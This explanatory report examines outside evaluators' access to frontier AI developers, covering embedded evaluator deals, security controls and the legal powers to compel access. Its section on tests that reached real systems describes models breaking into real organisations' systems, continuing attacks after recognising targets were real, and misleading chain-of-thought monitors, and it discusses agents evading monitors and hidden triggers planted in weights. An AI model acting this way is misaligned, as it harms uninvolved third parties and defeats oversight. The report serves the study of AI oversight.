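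*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* describes a dilemma for evaluators who are refused a record. If they respond with their best guess, a company benefits from hiding records that are worse than they expect. But if they automatically give a bad score to any company that refuses, the scores no longer represent what they believe, and a company can dismiss them as uninformed. Evaluators could avoid much of this problem by publishing their risk estimate and a description of the access behind it as two separate results.

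METR's proposal of October 2026 would make that second result routine, and it is the most useful standard for judging the newer arrangements. According to CNA, METR asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones adds that METR wanted evaluators who run their own experiments to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. The proposal covers a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and METR also wanted to analyse internal incidents.

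The table compares the *Frontier Risk Report* with the embedded arrangements that followed.

| Arrangement | Scope | Duration and people | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, *Frontier Risk Report* | Risks from AI agents inside four developers | 16 February to 16 March 2026; METR staff | Most capable internal models with raw chain of thought; confidential information on capabilities, internal use, monitoring and pace of progress | Companies supplied the information and could leave silently |
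| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Six METR staff from October 2026 | Company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams; conversations with staff | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints; code, training data, rewards and reasoning; records of changes to training; monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Agreed claims, models and periods only; staff whom OpenAI selects; OpenAI may withhold material on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
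| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A first phase; a broader test of monitoring awaits agreement on scope | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records for that run | One training run; narrower than METR's proposal |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; both sides intend about eight more in early 2027 | Selected models, tests and results; safety documents; researchers | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
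| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

### Anthropic's three tiers

METR's placement at Anthropic comes closest to the October proposal. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic lets its employees share information with the six METR researchers as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the company is encouraging employees to do so. An evaluator can therefore follow up on a remark or an unfamiliar project name without first negotiating for the relevant file. The METR team also started with some background, having reviewed several of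 Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year.

Model architecture is the most likely of the placement's three exclusions to cause trouble. Customer data and legal advice may matter in a particular incident, but a new architecture could undermine a whole type of evidence. For example, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out, evaluators who relied on its chain of thought would see less of that reasoning and might not know why. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that companies may regard information that evaluators consider relevant to risk as crucial intellectual property.

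Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations, those in the middle tier receive more information, and METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Its access may be enough to judge the chapter's argument, but would not let SecureBio look for relevant incidents that the chapter left out. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access after the review.

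According to Infobae, Anthropic's conditions for outside evaluators include economic and operational independence, and access to information about how the company trained its models and how their safeguards work. Its arrangement with Accenture's Faculty does not fit easily with the independence condition, because Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already does business with Accenture. Deep access is less valuable when the evaluator has a commercial reason to ignore what it finds, and Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter against embedding any firm that has other significant business with the developer.

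### Do OpenAI's terms meet Altman's pledge?

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Many safety researchers immediately objected that the terms fell well short of the pledge.

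Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo's terms let it talk only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee without that approval therefore cannot informally tell Apollo about an unreported problem.

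OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. This helps only if the assessors already know whom to ask for, and by asking they reveal to OpenAI what they are looking into.

Zvi's broader objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's planned second assessment would come closest, because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions, but it is only a shared intention for now. Zvi also thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract research, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

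Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left, and that he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise. Former employees in a dispute with the company are not neutral, but the published terms support their main complaint.

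ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on frontier assurance, called this deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time, and the company pointed out that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. OpenAI also linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a link Zvi finds plausible. The accord requires only an independent auditor or evaluator, so OpenAI could comply with it and still break Altman's commitment.

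For its question about training, Apollo may see much of the technical material an OpenAI researcher would use, including rewards and reasoning from the training runs. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable. This is far more access than METR received for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

But the arrangement as a whole does not resemble ordinary employment. Employees do not usually need permission to talk to their colleagues about work, and a six-week or four-month project with a fixed scope is closer to consulting. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The lack of standards does not explain that difference very well, since Anthropic had agreed to broader terms a month earlier without standards.

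"Employee-like" is a poor contractual term because employees in different roles see very different files. A developer could truthfully compare an evaluator to an employee in sales or to one who investigates dangerous model behaviour. METR's version, an employee studying similar questions, is much better because it specifies which employee to compare with.

### Can six people examine a whole laboratory?

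Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that even METR's access at Anthropic will be enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its programme to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Krell thinks the comparison works against the company, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal reports and to leave some of the material unread.

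Suppose that one in every 10,000 transcripts of internal use shows an agent doing something seriously wrong. A team that reads 1,000 transcripts at random has only about a 10% chance of seeing such a case (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). For a 95% chance, the team would have to read about 30,000. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, or more than ten weeks of full-time work for six people.

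A good monitoring system greatly reduces how much the team has to read. If a system flags half of the bad transcripts and one in every 1,000 harmless ones, it will flag about 63 out of 60,000, including three bad ones on average. The team still has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad case, and can read everything flagged in little more than five hours.

The saving depends on the monitor catching half of the bad cases. If the agents have learned to evade it, the 63 transcripts may all be harmless and the team will be wrongly reassured. A small team should therefore spend a good share of its effort attacking the monitoring system, as METR and Redwood have done, before it relies on the alerts. The team could also have AI read the transcripts, but this is not yet dependable. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in used AI agents to read much of their material, and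 Mother Jones reports that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Krell's objection is strongest against any claim that six people have cleared a whole company, and weaker against narrower conclusions. Apollo will also have six people at OpenAI, but with four claims to assess in four months, it may reach a firmer answer on each than METR can on all of Anthropic's risks and practices. However, Apollo may never learn about a danger outside those claims. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, welcomed METR's placement as exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Krell also said he would rather have it than not, but he wants the number of embedded staff to grow as models become more capable.

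More staff would let METR read more transcripts but would not correct a biased selection. The calculation assumes that the evaluators draw their transcripts at random from the full set. If the developer chose the 30,000 transcripts, the evaluators could read every one and still know very little about the rest.

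## How can access be given without leaks or accidents?

Outside evaluation creates two hazards. An evaluator may leak the model or the developer's trade secrets, or fail to prevent their theft. The model may also escape the test environment and harm people who aren't involved. The developer has to limit what people can take away to prevent leaks, and what the model can reach to prevent accidents.

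### What the Access-Risk Matrix scores

The most detailed account of the first hazard comes from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. The taskforce held three online workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including staff from frontier developers, evaluators and security specialists. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, May 2026) presents the resulting Access-Risk Matrix. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project.

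The matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of harm. A "high" rating means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps significantly, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited. The table shows some of the ratings, with a dash where the matrix has none.

| Type of access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access never revoked |
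|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Altering internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

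These ratings are expert judgements, presented as indicative, and some of the threats are still hypothetical. The ratings also don't measure how often each harm occurs, so a developer can use them to choose precautions but not to calculate its expected losses.

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to alter a model's internals the most dangerous type of access. Read access to the weights carries a risk of theft, but someone who can change them may remove the safeguards or plant a hidden trigger. Such a change affects everyone who uses the model afterwards, whereas tricking a model into ignoring its safety training affects only that session.

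This ranking is awkward for evaluators because it covers fine-tuning, which was the most useful form of access in the sandbagging contest. But the danger depends heavily on which copy of the model they alter. If they fine-tune a separate copy on the developer's servers, and the developer deletes it afterwards, no customer receives the altered model. Someone could still misuse or steal that copy while it exists, but that risk is much smaller. An agreement can therefore allow fine-tuning of an isolated copy and forbid changes to any version the developer will release.

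Stolen credentials and access that nobody revokes make every other risk worse. A thief with an evaluator's key can do whatever the evaluator could, and may go unnoticed if the evaluation ended months ago. Suppose 50 outside testers hold keys, and each key has an independent 1% chance per year of being stolen. The chance that at least one key is stolen while it still works is about 40% if the keys stay valid all year, and about 4% if they expire after a month.

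The paper's clearest example of a leak through outside access is Meta's LLaMA model. Meta distributed it to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including the weights, then appeared on a public file-sharing network. Setting an expiry date on access can't recover copies that a developer has already handed over.

### Safeguards and what they cost the evaluator

A developer can avoid Meta's problem by keeping the weights on its own machines and having evaluators work on site. METR's staff at Anthropic already work this way. Working on site makes it harder to take secrets out, but evaluators may have to leave their own tools behind, and they depend on the developer for all their computers and network connections.

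A secure computing environment, which evaluators log in to remotely and cannot export files from, can offer similar protection. To protect the weights, the developer can add a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that hides its contents from the rest of the machine. Evaluators lose time getting software to work in these environments and may be unable to take out the transcripts they need to defend a disputed finding. If the developer must approve every file that leaves, it can also delay the files it finds unwelcome. The agreement should therefore list what evaluators may remove without approval, such as scores and the prompts they wrote themselves.

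Logging helps a developer catch a tester who is copying the model's answers in bulk to train a rival model. But the logs also show the developer what the evaluator is asking, often before there are any results. The developer could train the model on those questions or work out which weakness the evaluator suspects. A reasonable compromise is to restrict the logs to security staff who do not work on the model, and to ban their use in training.

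Expiry dates cause the evaluator little trouble if they allow enough time for the work. But when access lasts only four days, as SecureBio's did, one broken tool could end the test. An agreement can prevent this by automatically extending access to make up for any time lost through the developer's faults. Requiring evaluators to destroy their data is a bigger problem, because nobody can recheck a conclusion after the transcripts are gone.

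Vetting covers the evaluator's staff and its security. Vetting is slow and expensive for a small organisation, and a developer that does its own vetting could use it to keep out critics. A security certificate that several developers accept would reduce both problems.

Limits on evaluators working for rival developers could do the most damage. The taskforce's list of controls includes "IP non-compete clauses" but does not define them. A broad clause barring evaluators from working with competitors would have prevented METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four developers. Because the field has only a few dozen organisations, such a clause could also leave some developers with no qualified evaluator. A narrower clause could forbid evaluators from using one developer's secrets to help another, and require separate teams for the most sensitive projects.

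The taskforce makes the developer responsible for all the technical controls, and the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for most of the others. The developer therefore has a lot of influence over how much these controls hinder the evaluator, unless the contract sets limits.

### METR's confidentiality policy and two near-misses

In February 2026, METR (2026) outlined its policy on confidential information. The policy has six levels, from public information to material that only certain staff may see. Staff call each unreleased model by an animal codename, even in private conversations where everyone knows which model it is. Only the researchers on an evaluation can run the model and read its answers. METR checks applicants' backgrounds and references, trains new staff with mock questioning, and keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

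These rules also have drawbacks. Colleagues outside the project cannot check the raw results. Staff may not use non-public information to comment on developers, and are asked to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to a certain capability. This limits what the people who know most about unreleased models can say about them.

METR's security had two notable failures that spring. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models in March and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its tests normally use a lot of computing power and partly because the credits were free. Because METR separated staff by project, the researcher whose key was stolen had no access to confidential models, which limited the damage.

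In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database of unpublished results. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but someone had included outputs from sensitive models by mistake. An independent security researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the attackers had obtained the data.

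The separation that worked in March would not have helped in May, because the sensitive data was already in the wrong place. METR has since hired a security lead, made its credentials expire sooner and moved its public services away from its internal systems. METR can make these improvements more easily than most evaluators because it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. A developer that demands the same security from a much smaller organisation may in effect be refusing it access.

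### Tests that reached real systems

The accidents of 2026 would have happened even with perfect secrecy. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The exercises took place in environments belonging to Irregular, a contractor that builds and helps run such tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

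Anthropic started looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It halted all its cyber evaluations the same day and had found the three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The review covered 141,006 runs, and six of them were involved in the incidents. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, harmful software from a test of Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 real systems. The third case involved an internal research model.

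That review missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation by METR. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in a test built by the same contractor. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. The January incident had gone undetected for about seven months. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, had already complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident known at the time, from April, went undetected for roughly three months.

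The company also changed its explanation. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. The research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, but usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the test. An evaluation body therefore can't rely on the model to notice the mistake and stop.

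In a different kind of accident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given it access. AISI reported this on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Diario TI's *Anthropic frena las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad* reports 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but announced stricter network controls, monitoring during runs and more review of its test designs.

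Dey mentions similar incidents at OpenAI and Meta in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*. There are probably more cases than the known ones, which come from organisations that searched their records and published what they found.

### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic resumed its internal cyber evaluations soon after the halt on 23 July but kept external evaluations of unreleased models on hold for "several weeks", according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Anthropic announced on 31 August that the external evaluations had restarted.

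The pause was a sensible response to environments that nobody had checked properly. It also meant that for a time Anthropic could test its unreleased models for hacking ability while outside evaluators could not. If a developer releases a model during such a pause, the public loses an independent check while the developer's controls are in doubt. An agreement could require the developer to delay the release until the outside test is done, or at least to disclose that the test did not take place.

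Outside organisations that test an unreleased Anthropic model with reduced cyber safeguards must now keep it in an isolated system with no internet access by default, check the system before testing, specify which actions are allowed and watch the model throughout. Anthropic also built a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

### What should an access agreement say?

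These practices are a good start, but the incidents suggest that agreements need more precise terms. For isolation, the agreement should name one person on each side to test every possible route to the internet before the first run and after any change to the environment. Telling the model in the prompt that it has no internet access should never count as a barrier. If the test needs the internet, as AISI's did, the agreement should list the permitted destinations and the environment should block all others. The prompt should also specify which systems the model may attack, which none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did.

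Each of Anthropic's seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of activity, so a live monitor that raised an alert in the first hour could have prevented much of what followed. The monitor should examine network traffic and the model's actions, because the model's account can mislead it. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read the chain of thought after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, although that result comes from the company's own tests.

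Either side should be able to stop a run immediately, without the other's consent, and any unexpected connection to an outside system should stop it automatically. The evaluator would then preserve the records and check whether other runs had the same fault. The agreement also needs to set conditions for restarting, including who confirms the repair. Without them, a developer could use a minor fault to end a test that was going badly for it. Internal and external tests should restart under the same conditions unless the fault is confined to the evaluator's environment.

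Liability is less settled. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which commits it to repairing its processes but not necessarily to paying for the damage. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* notes that the cases raise questions about who is liable. In the Irregular cases, both companies missed the open connection, and both could have monitored the runs more closely. The simplest rule would be to assign each control to one party, which pays if the control fails, but that would not divide the cost of joint failures like these. An agreement therefore needs fixed shares for joint failures, and insurance to cover them.

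Hurel and colleagues suggest liability waivers or safe-harbour terms for good-faith research. These would protect a careful evaluator from claims by the developer, but not from claims by third parties who never agreed to the terms, such as a company whose data a model copied. The developer should compensate these third parties first, then recover a share from the evaluator if the evaluator was careless. The developer usually has far more money, and a small nonprofit that faced the whole bill might refuse to run the most dangerous tests.

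### Do security concerns justify shallow access?

A developer could argue that every outsider with deep access is another route to theft, and that a small nonprofit is an easier target than a large company. METR's near-misses make this a reasonable concern. It is a good argument against handing out copies of the weights or giving confidential material to an evaluator with poor security.

The risk of leaks is a weak argument for limiting evaluators to ordinary queries. The taskforce rated such queries as a medium risk for model theft and a high risk for getting round safeguards, so query access needs protection too. Evaluators can also have deeper access without holding the weights.

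The accidents are an even weaker reason to keep access shallow. The models did harm because they had tools, an internet connection and no cyber filters, none of which depended on evaluators seeing weights or training records. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, but a test with those safeguards on could miss what the model can do without them. Proper isolation would protect outsiders while still letting evaluators test the model with the safeguards off.

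Participants at a RUSI event in May 2026 concluded that access through ordinary interfaces was no longer enough for advanced models, and that access should deepen in proportion to the evaluation's goals and the risks involved (RUSI, *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*). The first recommendation in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. A developer that refuses access on security grounds should therefore have to name the specific risk and explain why an isolated copy, a secure environment or a shorter-lived key would not reduce it enough.

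## Who can require a developer to grant access?

Most evaluators who have tested a frontier model before release did so with the developer's permission. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand access to models on the EU market and to fine developers that refuse. METR, Apollo and other private evaluators gain access through this power only if the Commission appoints them. US state lawmakers have focused more on disclosure and audits than on a right to test models.

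### Invitation, contract and law

A developer that invites an evaluator decides what access to offer and can withdraw it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* depended on four such invitations, and public bodies rely on them too. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. ENISA would have had little recourse if Anthropic had withdrawn the offer.

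A contract makes the offer binding, but it is hard to enforce. A court would probably take much longer to rule than the few weeks before a release, and an evaluator that sued one developer might struggle to get work from the others. The contract may also allow the developer to refuse access, as Apollo's with OpenAI does in some cases. When SecureBio lost one of its agreed days with Astra, it could disclose the shortfall but not recover the time. Contracts are much more useful if they include remedies that work within days, such as an automatic extension.

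A law can penalise a developer for refusing access, whatever the developer thinks of the evaluator. It can also let someone else choose the evaluator, which matters if the developer would prefer a lenient one.

### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based (scope article, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. The AI Office enforces the rules on these models for the Commission.

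| Provision | What the Commission can do | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and other information | General-purpose models |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model and demand the access needed to do so | General-purpose models |
| Article 93 | Require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | General-purpose models |
| Article 101 | Impose fines | Developers of general-purpose models |
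| Articles 75a to 75d | Inspect premises, interview people, make commitments binding, and impose fines and periodic penalties | AI systems built on the company's own model, or built into very large platforms |

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, plus anything else it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

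The Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 if this information is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. It can carry out the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts to do it. According to the summary on EUR-Lex, the article mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

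That wording left a lot open to dispute, but an implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 has settled much of it. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), access may include the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and alter the system's state while it runs. It may cover every level of access the developer's employees have, and more. The developer must make sure that no technical or other restriction seriously hinders the evaluation.

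The Commission's decision sets the deadline for granting access and can specify minimum speed and capacity, so a developer could not comply by offering a connection too slow to run the tests. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This keeps the test questions from the developer but somewhat weakens security.

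On paper, these terms are far broader than those OpenAI gave its four assessors in November. But they mainly concern the model, and checking company practice also requires private conversations with staff. Mondaq describes interviews and inspections of premises as powers over AI systems under Article 75a. ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, appears to fit that category. Parliament and the member states added these powers in July 2026, and some of the procedure is still unsettled. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the Commission opened a consultation on draft rules in October and planned to adopt them by the end of the year.

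The independence rules may make it harder to find experts. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contract in at least the previous twelve months with any developer, not just the one under investigation. The rules do not automatically exclude anyone, but they count against many of the people with the most experience of frontier models.

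The Commission can appoint members of its Scientific Panel directly. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel has 60 experts, most of them academics. One is Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo, which now works under contract at OpenAI. If the Commission applied the test strictly, it might have to exclude him from evaluating any developer. A more practical rule would exclude people with recent ties to the developer under investigation and require disclosure of other ties.

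### What a refusal would cost

A developer that intentionally or negligently ignores an information request, gives misleading answers or denies access for an evaluation risks a fine under Article 101. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to developers with a turnover below €500 million.

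A fine might not persuade a developer to grant access if it expected the evaluation to keep a very profitable model off the market. Article 93 lets the Commission restrict or withdraw the model, which is a stronger threat. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious harm, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission temporarily block a model based on a preliminary finding that the developer broke the rules.

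Developers have some protection against misuse of these powers. They can object to an expert's independence or qualifications, and they have at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine. These safeguards are reasonable, but they could easily prolong a contested case until after the developer has released a newer model.

### What does the Code of Practice add?

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, including through adversarial testing, but does not say that outsiders must do it. A recital mentions internal or independent external testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described a stronger requirement than the text contains when she said in Lisbon that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar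 OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply, contains the firmer commitment. Its signatories promise that qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own teams, will test such models. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exemption could be easy to use because the field is so small.

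OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, must still comply with the Act, but could argue that thorough internal tests satisfy Article 55. The Commission would then have to show why those tests were inadequate.

The Code requires "appropriate" access but does not settle what that means. Charnock and colleagues point out that the word can refer to best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. A developer that offered only query access and an evaluator that asked for access to activations could both claim to be following the Code. If best practice means what the leading developers usually do, they can keep the standard low by all offering very little access. The Commission could fix this by publishing the access it expects for each kind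 of risk, and the list in its implementing regulation would be a good starting point.

### Four months of enforcement

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it sent two sets of information requests. One set went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the requests had been sent that week. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, which is consistent with Euractiv's report, while Mondaq gives 29 August.

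It is less clear whether the requests were binding. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, says they were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, a "simple" request creates no duty to reply, although a misleading reply can lead to a fine. Article 91 has no such category for models and obliges the developer to supply what the Commission requests, so the title probably did not make the requests optional. Virkkunen says in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* that every company replied, so nobody has tested the point.

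In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. According to Constantin's account of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

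The Commission sent both companies more questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had since changed. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and still lacked complete information. She added that companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing. Companies can't answer questions about what they don't know, which is a good argument for moving on to direct evaluation.

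There had been no public sign of an Article 92 evaluation or a fine by late November. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves.

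The Commission has limited capacity to check those declarations. In the months before enforcement began, Virkkunen said in answer to a parliamentary question that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reported in September that the Commission was building secure environments to test advanced models itself, and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. Until these environments are ready, the Commission will depend heavily on outside experts or on the developers' own computers.

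### Does the Act reach a model before release?

The legal dispute over the break-ins could decide whether the Commission gets access in time to influence a release. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it was a stretch to treat an escape from a test as putting an agent into service (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)).

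An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Scannell's reading fits the text better, since an accidental escape would not normally count as placing a product on the market, but the Commission's reading fits the purpose of the law, because an attack harms its victims equally whether or not the model is on sale.

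Even if the Commission wins this argument, its evaluators may have no right to test an unreleased model that has stayed inside its environment. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes a power to evaluate models before release, but this is difficult to reconcile with the official's statement. The Commission could demand the weights of a released model and still have no say in how long outside evaluators get to test the next one before release. The Code's promise of independent evaluation is therefore the more useful protection before release, although it binds only companies that signed the Code.

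### American audits and voluntary government testing

No federal law in the United States gives evaluators a general right to test frontier models. The FRONTIER Act is only a bill, and the president opposes federal AI legislation. Federal agencies can still demand records. Bot Mutiny relays a report by Axios that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands on 14 October for documents about safety incidents. A court can enforce these demands, but they cover only documents and don't give the agency access to the models.

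The state measures differ in what they would require:

- **Illinois SB 315** provides for annual independent audits from 2028. A developer may release several models between two audits, so this is better suited to checking company practice than to deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.
- **California SB 813**, as introduced in 2025, would have private bodies approved by the state certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and its reward would be a defence against some lawsuits over harm. A developer that refused to open its records would lose that benefit but would not pay a fine.
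- **California AB 1405**, in its 2025 form, would regulate the auditors. They would have to enrol with the state and follow rules on conduct and conflicts of interest. The bill would not oblige a frontier developer to hire one or dictate what the auditor could see.
- **New York's RAISE Act**, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It does not require an outside auditor. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

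For the developer with a turnover of €20 billion, New York's higher penalty would be around half a percent of the maximum EU fine. A penalty of that size may be enough to make a company file a report, but it would be a weak incentive to hand over what the company considers a crucial trade secret.

Government institutes rely on developers' voluntary cooperation to test models. CAISI works through agreements with developers, and the UK's AISI has no statutory power to demand access to a model. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, sixteen companies promised to consider results from outside evaluators, including their home governments, "as appropriate", according to Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*. That wording leaves the decision to the company. Government institutes may also get too little time for testing. Charnock and colleagues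 note that AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

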